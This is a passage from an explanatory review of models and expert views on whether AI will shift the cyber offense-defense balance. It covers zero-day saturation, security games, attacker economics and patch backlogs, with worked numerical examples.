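- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

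As investment grows, the attacker's success must first rise and then fall. The attacker achieves nothing with no investment but can exploit gaps with some. Once the defender saturates the attack surface, the attack fails at every point.

Aggregative success holds for an attacker who wants to compromise as many systems as possible and for one who needs only one. It doesn't hold for an attacker who has to destroy all ten copies of a company's data, because destroying one copy achieves nothing.

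Missile defense probably doesn't reach saturation. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 80% of the time. On average, 2 missiles get through if the enemy launches 10, and 20 if it launches 100, so growth on both sides helps the attacker. To reverse this, the ship would need enough interceptors to form a virtual wall around itself, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that so many could fly without getting in each other's way.

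Some computer defenses may have the same problem. In loose theoretical notes, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) compares a defender who plugs the holes it finds with one who can only watch them, such as a company that monitors an old machine for intruders because it can't update it. If both sides get better at finding holes, the defender who plugs them gains an advantage, because the holes eventually run out. But the attacker benefits if the defender can only watch, because the defender's attention is limited and every new hole takes up some of it.

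### Why Blotto games show no effect of scale

The Blotto and Lotto games lack saturation too. A player can always beat the other on a target by committing more to it, and if both double every amount, the outcome on each target stays the same. In the zero-day model, coverage of each flaw has a ceiling. Once the defender has found and fixed a flaw, an attacker gains nothing by studying it for another year.

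Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, which they describe as similar to but distinct from Blotto, explicitly limits how much force an attacker can use at any one point. In their main example, a border has ten points where an attacker could break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker concentrates its army on as few points as it can, but each point has room for only 1 unit of attackers. The attacker loses 2 units for every unit of defenders it has to destroy.

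With 2 units on each side, the attacker fills two points, meets 0.2 units of defenders at each, and loses 0.4 units at each, so 1.2 units get through in total. With 4 units on each side, it fills four points but loses 0.8 units at each, so only 0.8 units get through in total. With 5 or more units on each side, nothing gets through.

The ceiling helps the defender by limiting how far the attacker can concentrate its army. Without it, the attacker could send its whole army to one point. If the defender still spread its army evenly, only a tenth of its units would be there. The attacker would then get 80% of its army through, whether each side had 5 units or 5,000.

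A ceiling on how much protection each system can use would also help the defender in the weakest-link game. Without one, the company with 300 systems needed 300 times the attacker's budget for an even chance of holding all of them. If $100,000 bought all the protection a system could use, and no attacker could beat full protection, the company could hold every system against an attacker with any budget for $30 million. Few security products offer anything close to full protection, but a correct fix for a particular flaw does stop everyone who tries to use that flaw.

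Scale can also matter without a ceiling. Cunningham's notes discuss the Tullock contest function, a standard economics formula in which each side's chance of winning is proportional to its effort raised to some power. If the power is the same for both sides, only the ratio of their efforts matters. If it is 1 for the attacker and 2 for the defender, the attacker has an even chance when each side's effort is 1 unit, but only 1 chance in 11 when each side's effort is 10. The defender's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that its returns increase faster.

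### Changing the assumptions

The zero-day model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that every unit of effort finds a new flaw, that everything happens in one round and that nobody adds flaws in the meantime. In an appendix, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider each of the model's simplifying assumptions and conclude that reasonable changes, such as correlated discoveries or diminishing returns, don't affect the basic mechanism. The size of the effect can still change a lot, as some simple variants of the ten-flaw example show.

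Correlation between discoveries favors the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that attackers and defenders using highly optimized tools may find more of the same flaws than people do today. In the extreme case, both sides use a tool that finds the ten flaws in the same order. With equal effort, the attacker then never gets a zero-day. With triple the defender's effort, the attacker still expects 2 zero-days when the defender spends 1 unit, compared with 2.7 when discoveries are independent, and 6 instead of 6.3 when the defender spends 3. Correlation therefore helps a defender much more when it searches as hard as the attacker than when it searches far less.

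Linear returns are unrealistic because testers start to find the same flaws again. Suppose each unit of effort finds one of the ten flaws at random, whether or not that side already knows about it. Then 10 units find only about 6.5 flaws on average. With equal effort, the expected number of zero-days still peaks at about 2.5, but at 10 units each it is 2.3 instead of zero. It falls below 0.1 only when each side puts in 44 units. The defender still wins eventually, but no amount of effort guarantees that it has found every flaw, and the last few take the most effort to find.

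Garfinkel and Dafoe hypothesize that adding more rounds would not usually change the pattern, though they say they haven't explored this in depth. But an attacker who needs only one zero-day may be able to attack before the last round. Suppose each side finds one flaw a month, in its own random order, until both have found all ten. The attacker can expect to find 4.5 of the flaws before the defender does, and it can use each one until the defender finds it too, although it has no zero-days left at the end. If AI eventually brings defenders to saturation, attackers may first have more zero-days than ever.

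HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for reporting flaws, worked with researchers from MIT and Harvard on a model of the zero-day market that includes attackers' stockpiles. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* presents the model and concludes that encouraging better discovery tools and techniques is a more efficient way to shrink the stockpiles than paying for individual flaws. Such payments were still found to be effective, especially in less mature software.

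The most doubtful assumption is that the stock of flaws is fixed, because developers keep changing their software. Suppose they add 100 flaws to a product every year, and the defender finds and fixes half of all the flaws present each year. The number left after each year's search settles at 100. If the defender finds and fixes 90%, it settles at about 11. If the defender can fix only 80 flaws a year, however many there are, the stock grows by 20 every year. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow for new flaws when they say that defense would be decisively favored if defenders could find large majorities of the flaws in their systems and outpace the arrival of new ones.

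### Who expects defenders to win, and on what conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe credit the security expert Bruce Schneier with suggesting that defenders will eventually be able to find and fix every flaw in a piece of software. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2018) argued that AI could overturn the attacker's longstanding advantage on the internet. Attackers already benefited from the speed and scale of computers, while defenders relied more on human work that AI might take over. Schneier called AI the most promising technology he had seen "for bringing defense up to par with offense", a more modest claim than that defenders would win outright. He also expected AI to create new asymmetries that nobody could foresee.

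Schneier gave a fuller version of the argument in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026). The same AI tools help both sides find flaws, but they are more valuable to the defender, who can fix a flaw and permanently deny it to attackers. Schneier imagines developers using these tools routinely, so that new software has no easily found flaws. Defenders could also share what they discover, so that each pays only part of the cost. But attackers save in a similar way, because they can use one flaw against many targets.

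Schneier presents this future as optimistic and says it depends on several unknowns. AI has to get much better at writing secure code, since the software it wrote at the time was generally full of flaws. It has to write reliable fixes, which may be harder than finding the flaws, and customers have to install them quickly. It also has to find the subtle flaws that remain after the obvious ones are gone. Attackers may also be able to manipulate the defenders' AI agents, and Schneier is unsure whether anyone will ever solve that problem.

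Old software is particularly hard to secure because many internet-connected devices have no security team behind them, and some can't accept updates. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the defender can't saturate an attack surface that includes such devices, however many flaws it finds. Schneier suggests that AI systems could block attacks before they reach the vulnerable software, but he considers this less valuable than fixing the software.

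People are part of the attack surface too. Schneier expects that if defenders removed every software flaw, attackers would turn to tricking users and stealing passwords. The N in the zero-day model doesn't include these methods, so attacks could still succeed if N were zero.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is more confident. It found 271 flaws in Firefox using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Soon afterwards, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* declared that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Bobby Holley, who wrote the post, argues that attackers benefit when people can find flaws that machines can't, because an attacker can spend months of expensive human work finding a single flaw, while a defender can't afford to examine everything that way. Holley reports that Mozilla has found no kind of flaw that people can find and the model can't.

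The zero-day model shows why the gap would matter. Suppose there are ten flaws, and the defender's automated tools can detect only eight. An attacker with enough skilled people can still get two zero-days, however long the defender runs its tools. An AI model that can find all ten makes saturation possible for the first time. A footnote to *The zero-days are numbered* adds the condition that software has to remain comprehensible to humans. If AI-assisted development makes bugs more complex faster than AI-assisted analysis can find them, the advantage could return to the attacker.

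Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla, assuming that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly.

PentesterLab (2026), a company that sells security training, gives another reason for optimism. Teams that develop exploits for sale work in secret, so they can't send their targets' code to the best commercial AI models and have to run weaker ones on their own machines. Defenders can use the best models on their own code. If PentesterLab is right, AI would increase D more than A and bring saturation closer. But this disadvantage applies mainly to attackers who need that level of secrecy. Schneier says that criminal and government hackers are already using AI and the models people can run themselves are becoming more powerful.

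It is hard to estimate how close defenders are to saturation. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, offers a guess that Mythos Preview and earlier methods had probably found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the programs that defenders had searched with that model. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if both sides have independently found 75% of the flaws, the attacker's expected number of zero-days is still three quarters of its peak. The LessWrong post predicts that attackers and defenders who use the same AI model will find many of the same flaws, which would reduce this number. It also predicts that defenders will win the search for zero-days in the long run, after a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027.

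The main objection is that new code will keep adding flaws, and AI is helping people write much more of it. The post's answer is to search the code before release. In the earlier example, developers added 100 flaws a year. If they found 90 before release, only 10 would reach a version that attackers could examine. But if AI helped the developers write ten times as much code with the same density of flaws, finding 90% would still let 100 a year through. To get back to 10, they would have to find 99%.

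Schneier expects some of the new code to be less exposed. AI can write what he calls instant software, which one person or organization needs for a particular job and may delete afterwards. Attackers usually can't get a copy to study, and a flaw in one program is less likely to exist in thousands of others. But he also expects a lot of this software to stay in use for a long time, and some of it to end up in shared libraries, where attackers can download it and look for flaws.

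## The view that neither side has a built-in advantage

A third group of writers denies that either side has a general advantage. They start from the point that an attacker has no reason to attack even a weak target if it expects to spend more than it gains. They argue that the balance therefore depends on what an attack is worth, what it costs and how many attackers there are, and AI could change all three.

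### Benefits as well as costs

Rebecca Slayton, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, objects to measuring the balance by cost alone. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she compares two differences:

(attacker's benefit − attacker's cost) relative to (defender's benefit − defender's cost)

Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio-for-success compares only what the two sides spend, so an attack that costs more than the defense against it looks like a success for the defender, even if the attacker was willing to pay it.

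Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plants. She concludes that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence, because to damage centrifuges covertly, the attackers had to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure inside them, and engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down. But both sides valued the program at far more than they spent, so Slayton warns against assuming that high costs will keep attackers away from power plants and other infrastructure.

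Slayton's full article behind that brief, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, adds that the balance depends heavily on an organization's skill. She accepts that attackers have an edge in a random search for flaws in a very complex system, as Anderson argued with Paddy and Brian. But a well-run organization can check its software before release and can see all of its own systems, while the attacker sees only a few ways in. She blames most defensive failures so far on poor management.

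Slayton argues that it makes sense to discuss the balance only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. This view fits the evidence from Stuxnet, but it makes general predictions about AI difficult. AI agents might provide more expertise in industrial control systems than most human attackers have, which would reduce one of the costs that protected Iran. They would help less with details that the engineers never wrote down.

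### Arguments on both sides

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that other writers had made for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. Some concern diplomacy, law or bureaucracy. Several of the arguments about allocation come in opposing pairs.

An attacker needs only one success and can keep trying after many failures, but each attempt may have to get past every one of several defenses, such as a firewall, antivirus software and a system that looks for unusual behavior. AI lets attackers make more attempts and defenders run more layers of protection. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates that a few more layers can offset a huge increase in independent attacks.

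Attackers choose whom to strike and what to do once they are inside, but defenders can limit those choices by deciding which systems to connect and keeping the most dangerous functions off the internet. Lohn thinks that expert-level AI, if it became widely available, could let small organizations configure their systems as well as the largest companies do. Because they have fewer systems to protect, some small organizations might even become harder targets than the large companies.

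There are also far more defenders than attackers. When one defender spots a new technique, its security provider can often protect thousands of others automatically. AI could weaken this advantage by making it easier to become an attacker and by giving each attacker more agents. But an attacker inside someone else's network can't easily run a large AI model there or send much data out without drawing attention, while the defender can use as much computing power as it can afford.

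Lohn doesn't weigh these arguments against one another, so having nine on each side doesn't show that the sides are evenly matched. CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, concludes from the study that there is no single answer to whether AI will favor offense or defense. It expects defenders to gain more if AI can reliably do the work that now overwhelms them and they keep up with new discoveries, but calls this outcome "far from guaranteed".

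### Security games

In a security game, the defender commits to a pattern of protection and the attacker then picks a target. The defender usually commits to probabilities, such as guarding one door on 70% of days and another on 30%. The attacker learns the probabilities but not where the guard is today. A game in which one side commits first is called a Stackelberg game. Lou and Vorobeychik's *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games* lists Los Angeles International Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service among the users of systems based on such games.

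Suppose a company has two systems, worth 10 and 5 to an attacker. It has one unit of protection, enough to make one system completely safe at a time. If it always protects the more valuable system, the attacker takes the other and gets 5. If it protects each system half the time, the attacker goes for the more valuable one and still gets 5 on average.

The company does best by making the two systems equally attractive to the attacker, which means protecting the first system 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3 of the time. The attacker then expects 10 × 1/3, or 3.33, from the first system and 5 × 2/3, also 3.33, from the second. Any shift of protection toward one system would give the attacker more than 3.33 on the other. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) uses the same principle of equal attractiveness to solve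 a game in which one team protects any number of tanks against another team's drones.

If an attack costs 4, neither system is worth attacking, because the attacker would lose 0.67 on average. The company needs only 0.8 units to deter attacks. Protecting the first system 60% of the time and the second 20% of the time brings the expected gain from attacking either one down to 4. If AI reduces the cost of an attack to 3, the company has to protect the systems 70% and 40% of the time. That takes 1.1 units, so it can no longer deter every attack with one.

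| Cost of an attack | Protection needed, system worth 10 | Protection needed, system worth 5 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

As long as an attack costs more than 3.33, the company loses nothing. Just below that cost, the attacker strikes, and the company's expected loss jumps from zero to 3.33 (assuming it loses what the attacker gains). A defender that has gone years without an attack could therefore be close to the threshold without knowing it.

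Cheaper attacks also make more systems worth attacking. Suppose that 20 of the 300 systems in the earlier example are worth $100,000 each to an attacker, the other 280 are worth $2,000 each, and an attack costs $5,000. Attacking any of the 280 would lose money even if they had no protection, so the company needs only 19 units, enough to protect the 20 valuable systems 95% of the time. If the cost of an attack falls to $1,000, the valuable systems need slightly more protection and the other 280 each need it half the time, which raises the total to about 160 units.

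Iqbal and colleagues also penalize the attacker for striking a protected target. In the two-system example, even a penalty of 1 would let the company deter every attack with one unit when attacks cost 3. Penalties could include arrests, sanctions or the loss of a valuable exploit. But Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that such models assume that the attacker can observe the defender's commitment and that each side knows the other's payoffs, which is often untrue.

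### What to reveal and what to hide

In the two-system game, the company benefits if the attacker knows the true probability that each system is protected. Suppose an attack costs 4 and the attacker wrongly believes that the company protects each system half the time. It expects to gain 5 from the more valuable system, before subtracting the cost, so it attacks. Its true expected gain is 3.33, which is less than the cost, so on average both sides lose. If the company had published its probabilities, the attacker would have stayed away.

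Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, reached a similar conclusion for a defender that doesn't know which locations the attacker values most. In their model, the defender does better by making its allocation public than by keeping it secret, because visible protection influences where the attacker strikes. The defender may even leave one location undefended to draw attacks away from places where they would do more harm.

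As in the weakest-link game, the company has to hide which system it is protecting at any given moment. If the attacker could see this, the company's best option would be to protect the more valuable system all the time, and it would lose 5 instead of 3.33. An attack that costs 4 would then be profitable again.

A defender may also benefit from hiding its weaknesses. The political scientist Robert Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considered a defender that knows which of its sites are weak when the attacker doesn't. Extra protection for a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may also reveal the weakness. Powell found that secrecy generally matters more unless weak sites are easier to improve than strong ones. When secrecy matters more, the defender should divide its resources the same way whichever site is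 weak. A company could follow both pieces of advice by announcing that it monitors all its systems at random times, without revealing which ones it thinks are weak.

### Why most weak users escape harm

Most internet users ignore most security advice, yet estimates from around 2010 put the share of users who had an account hijacked each year below 5%. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains the low rate by looking at the attacker's costs and revenue. Someone who attacks a million people has to make a profit on all the attempts together. Knowing the name of a person's dog might occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

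They say that such an attacker faces a "sum-of-effort" defense instead of a weakest-link one. The attacker's income depends on how well the whole population defends itself, so one careless user has little effect on whether the attack is profitable. That user may go unharmed because everyone else is careful enough to make the attack unprofitable.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, develops the argument. The rule that a defender must block every possible attack assumes that each user has a determined attacker of their own. With two billion users, that is impossible. Even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. An attacker who wants money must also satisfy this condition:

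average gain per attempt − average cost per attempt > 0

The gain is an average over all attempts, including failures. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money.

Mass attacks cost little more against two million people than against one million, but they are easy to notice and block. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that targeted attackers, who have to work on each victim individually, must identify and concentrate on people with much more to steal than average.

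Profitable victims are hard to identify when they are rare. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures for mammograms, which give a positive result about 14.5 times as often for women with cancer as for women without it.

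A sign that works well in one population can also be nearly useless in another. If one person in 100 is a profitable victim and a sign identifies them with 90% confidence, the same sign gives less than a 1% chance when only one person in 100,000 is profitable. (Herley's figure is 0.09%, but the approximation behind it doesn't hold at 90%, and the exact answer is 0.9%.)

Cheaper attacks make this problem much easier for the attacker. Suppose each success earns $1,000 and each attempt costs $50, so the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed to break even. The table shows what happens as the cost falls and everything else stays the same.

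| Cost per attempt | Success rate needed to break even | How much more common the sign must be among profitable victims |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 20 | about 500 times |
| $5 | 1 in 200 | about 50 times |
| $0.50 | 1 in 2,000 | about 5 times |
| $0.10 | 1 in 10,000 | no sign needed |

At 10 cents, the attacker breaks even by attacking everyone. Herley accepts that if attacks cost nothing, the old rule would apply again and users could not neglect any defense. He argues that the cost is never exactly zero, because otherwise attackers would strike every target continuously and spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

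Turning access into money is a large part of the remaining cost. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method banks can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice. According to Herley, the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. He also reports that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its operators only $2.7 million.

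This argument applies only to attackers who want money and don't care whose it is. An intelligence service that wants one engineer's files doesn't need to make a profit across a population, and that engineer can't rely on other people's defenses.

### Protection that moves attacks elsewhere

If attackers are scarce, one defender's protection can divert them to another defender. Lou and Vorobeychik model several defenders who each care only about their own losses. A single attacker strikes whichever target has the lowest chance of protection and breaks ties at random.

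Suppose ten companies each have one system worth $1 million. Full protection costs each company $400,000, and partial protection costs proportionally less. If all ten protect their systems half the time, each has a one in ten chance of being the target and expects to lose $50,000. A company that raises its protection to 51% pays another $4,000 and avoids the attack. The others have the same incentive, so the only stable outcome is that all ten protect their systems fully. Together they spend $4 million to prevent a single $1 million loss. They would be better off buying no protection and agreeing to share the loss.

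Overprotection can be worse when each company has several systems. If the ten companies have five such systems each, protecting all five would cost a company $2 million, more than it could lose in the one attack. No outcome is then stable, but in the closest thing to a stable one, the companies protect each system half the time, at a total cost of $10.5 million including the expected loss. Lou and Vorobeychik find that this kind of waste grows without limit in their simpler models as more defenders join. In a more general version, where a blocked attack can still do some harm, the ratio between the best possible result and the actual one usually levels off.

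The waste occurs because there is only one attack to avoid. If every company had its own attacker, one company's protection would no longer push attacks onto the others. Without protection, the ten single-system companies would then lose $10 million, so spending $4 million to prevent this would make sense. Cheap AI agents could therefore make security spending that looks excessive reasonable. Some protection also helps others, as when a company reports a new attack and its security provider blocks it for everyone.

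### How much defense is enough

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study when a defender has done enough to protect an AI system, such as an assistant that might read a document containing hidden malicious instructions. They ask whether repeated testing and repair can close every gap, and how much a defender should spend to keep attackers away.

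They prove that a defender will eventually close every gap if the number of possible attacks is finite and fixed, each remaining gap has at least some minimum chance of being found in every round of testing, and repairs work and last. With 1,000 gaps and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds are enough for a 95% chance of closing them all. With a million gaps, 1,682 rounds are enough, although keeping the chance at 1% would probably take far more testing per round.

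The result is weaker if the number of possible attacks keeps growing. The defender eventually closes each gap, but some gap may always be open, and a persistent attacker can keep looking for one.

Their answer about cost comes from a race. The defender pays for a rate of finding flaws and a rate of repairing systems after a break-in. The attacker observes both rates and decides how hard to search. A little searching gives the attacker a chance of finding a flaw first, and this chance is inversely proportional to the defender's discovery rate. If the attacker wins, it keeps its access for an average time that is inversely proportional to the repair rate. The first bit of effort is therefore worthless to the attacker when:

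discovery rate × repair rate ≥ attacker's value × attacker's productivity ÷ cost of effort

The attacker's value is what it gains per unit of time with access, and its productivity is the rate at which it finds flaws per unit of effort. Returns diminish as effort increases, so an attacker that gains nothing from the first unit of effort doesn't search at all. If AI made the attacker and the defender ten times faster at finding flaws, both sides of the condition would grow tenfold and the outcome would stay the same. Faster repair would then help the defender, while the attacker would benefit if each unit of effort took fewer resources.

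Deterrence is not always worth buying. In one numerical example, Majumdar and Chavan keep the defender's prices fixed and change only the attacker's cost of effort:

| Attacker's cost of effort | What the defender should buy | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing extra | 0% |
| 0.6 | Enough discovery and repair to deter the attacker | 0% |
| 0.25 | Some of both | 58% |
| 0.125 | Faster repair only | 73% |

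When attacks cost the least, preventing break-ins is too expensive, so the defender pays only to end them sooner. The attacker then has access for an expected 0.30 units of time, compared with 0.79 if the defender can't buy faster repair. In this example, changing only the cost of attacks can take the defender from perfectly safe to suffering a break-in most of the time.

Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real attacks. Their race also has only one attacker, who knows the defender's rates and decides once how hard to search. The next step they suggest is a repeated game with uncertain capabilities and repairs that don't always last.

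### If attackers are no longer scarce

The strongest reply to this view is that even if most people are safe because attackers are few and their time is expensive, cheap AI agents could remove both protections. Herley's example has two billion users and two million attackers, so if each attacker ran a thousand agents, there would be one agent for every user. Each agent could research its victim and adapt to what it found, which used to require a person's time. Attacks would still have to be profitable, but many more of them would be.

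However, attackers face limits other than human labor. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, which draws on an expert panel, points out that an attack has many steps, and that making one easier may only move the bottleneck to another. An agent that steals a million passwords still needs a way to get the money out. More attacks also give defenders more chances to notice a technique and block it. One panelist said that when a cheap new exploit appears, ransomware groups all use it at once and run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks. The institute expects the largest effects when AI can handle all the slow steps of an attack, or when it improves the quality of attacks without increasing their number.

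Fear of retaliation also restrains some attackers. One ransomware gang apologized after a partner attacked a children's hospital. But the Golden Gate Institute warns that AI could give advanced capabilities to people and small states that care less about the consequences. In the security game, this would reduce both the penalty for a failed attack and the cost of making one.

Small organizations have the most to lose from such a change, because many have relied on not being worth an attacker's time. Security software that uses the same cheap AI labor could replace that protection, but only if they install it before attacking them becomes profitable.

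## The view that repair speed decides the outcome

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone must confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix, and every organization that runs the software must then approve and install it. A fourth group of writers argues that this work, called remediation, holds defenders back more than the search for flaws does. If they are right, AI that finds flaws faster will help defenders little unless they can also repair them faster.

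### Why defenders automate less

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made the organizational case in a September 2026 blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Chismon starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

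Technical problems suit AI agents because an agent can tell when it has solved one. It can test whether an exploit works and try again if it fails. Defensive work often gives no such signal. If a company adds a firewall rule and no break-in follows, the rule may have worked, or nobody may have tried to break in.

Mistakes also harm the defender more than the attacker. A failed attack may only waste some of the attacker's time, but a faulty patch can cut off the staff's remote access or stop a business from trading. Suppose the company with 300 systems lets an agent install ten patches a year on each. If 1% of the installations break something, the company has 30 outages a year. An attacker's agent that failed 99% of the time could still be very useful. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same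 way attackers can".

This argument applies best to changes that are hard to undo. A company that can try an update on a copy of its systems, and reverse it within minutes, gets clearer feedback and risks less. Chismon allows for this with a framework for judging how risky it is to automate an action, based on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He recommends starting with low-risk jobs such as summarizing threat reports. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon says nobody has yet made such agents safe enough to act alone.

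### Organizations that install fixes slowly

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply a similar argument to "trailing-edge" organizations, which run a lot of old software, employ few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. Murphy and Stone object that Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling result assumes a defender who invests more as the threat grows. Many companies increase their security spending only after someone has attacked them. A British government survey found that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

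This neglect may have been a reasonable gamble while attackers were scarce, for the reasons Herley gave, but the losses can be very large when the gamble fails. In 2017 the WannaCry malware exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. It spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

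The credit agency Equifax lost records on about 148 million Americans in the same year. On March 6, the maker of a free software component that Equifax used announced a serious flaw. Equifax began patching immediately and finished within days, but missed one old web application. The intruders arrived on May 13, and Equifax took about 11 weeks to notice them and shut the application down. Staff had to remember which systems ran which software. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended an accurate inventory and automated patching, but Equifax had not acted on it.

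Both cases happened long before attackers had capable AI agents, so they show the harm slow repair can do but aren't direct evidence about AI. Murphy and Stone predict that AI will make such delays more dangerous, because attackers will turn a public notice about a flaw into a working exploit sooner and find forgotten servers faster. Equifax could also have used an AI agent to find its forgotten server, but someone would have had to buy the agent and act on its findings, and Equifax had already ignored an audit.

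### Two models of the backlog

The Cloud Security Alliance gives a simple formula for the number of open flaws that attackers can use. Call this number V. New usable flaws arrive at a rate ν, and defenders repair a share α of the open ones in each period, so V changes at the rate:

ν − αV

V stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at:

V = ν ÷ α

Suppose a company learns of 100 usable flaws a week and repairs 60% of its open flaws each week. The number of open flaws settles at 100 ÷ 0.6, or about 167, and each stays open for about 12 days on average. If the number of new flaws each week doubles, the number open still settles, but at twice the level.

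The outcome is much worse if the team can repair only 60 flaws a week. The backlog then grows by 40 every week and reaches 2,080 after a year. If the team repairs flaws in the order they arrived, a flaw that arrives at that point waits about 35 weeks to be repaired.

| Flaws arriving per week | Backlog after a year, if the team can repair up to 60 a week | Long-run backlog, if the team repairs 60% of open flaws each week |
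|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 83 |
| 100 | 2,080 | 167 |
| 200 | 7,280 | 333 |

The Alliance's formula assumes that repair work expands with the backlog. This is plausible for a company that installs updates automatically, because one update can close dozens of flaws. The fixed limit fits better where people must review each flaw by hand.

A team that can't repair every flaw can still repair the dangerous ones first. If 20 of the 100 weekly flaws are dangerous and the team can recognize them, it repairs all 20 and leaves only minor flaws waiting. If it can't tell them apart and chooses at random, the backlog grows by eight dangerous flaws each week and contains more than 400 of them after a year.

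A long backlog is also less alarming if attackers don't know what is in it. Finding a flaw doesn't create it, and the Alliance counts only flaws that attackers can use. If a company uses AI to find 2,080 old flaws in its own private code and repairs none of them, it is no easier to attack than before unless its list leaks or attackers find the same flaws independently.

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from the repair itself. Open-source projects develop their software in public, so anyone can read a fix before most users have installed it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, which makes it less useful for a project to keep quiet about a flaw while it prepares a release. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses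 cases where a project has fixed a flaw in its main code but not in a version that people use, so those users have no fix to install, however fast they are. Finding these gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy.

### What happens when discovery speeds up

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a company whose developers keep adding flaws. Defenders find a share of the undiscovered flaws each period, and AI multiplies that share. The backlog grows whenever flaws that need action arrive faster than the team can repair them.

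Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company's software contains 5,000 undiscovered flaws, developers add 50 a week, and testers find 1% of the undiscovered ones each week. Testers then find 50 a week, and a team that can repair 60 keeps up. If AI makes the search ten times faster, testers at first find flaws at a rate of 500 a week. As the old flaws run out, the rate falls back toward 50, because in the long run testers can't find flaws faster than developers add them.

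The backlog reaches about 4,000 after 38 weeks. The team then has at most ten repairs a week to spare, so clearing the backlog takes almost nine years in total. If the company also doubles its repair capacity to 120 a week, spare capacity rises from ten to 70 and the backlog is gone in about 15 months.

In this example, faster searching never increases the total number of unrepaired flaws. It turns undiscovered flaws into known ones, and the total falls by ten a week because the team now works at full capacity. The company is worse off only if the added findings harm it in some other way.

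Faghani includes two ways for this to happen. First, a team with too many reports gets worse at choosing the urgent ones. At a moderate setting of the model, a team that receives twice as many reports as it can assess is half as good at this, which doubles the risk from each open flaw. Second, AI may help attackers build exploits sooner. If a repair takes 60 days, cutting the time attackers need to build an exploit from 50 days to five increases the company's exposure from ten days to 55.

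Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems, with AI making discovery eight times faster. In a network with a few heavily connected hubs, doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.657. Weakening the connections between systems by 60% gave 0.828, and doing both gave 0.623. Faghani writes in the abstract that separating systems can work better than faster repair in such networks, but in these results faster repair gave the lower risk score. The simulation uses synthetic data, so neither ranking is based on measurements of real companies.

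### Splitting money between finding and fixing

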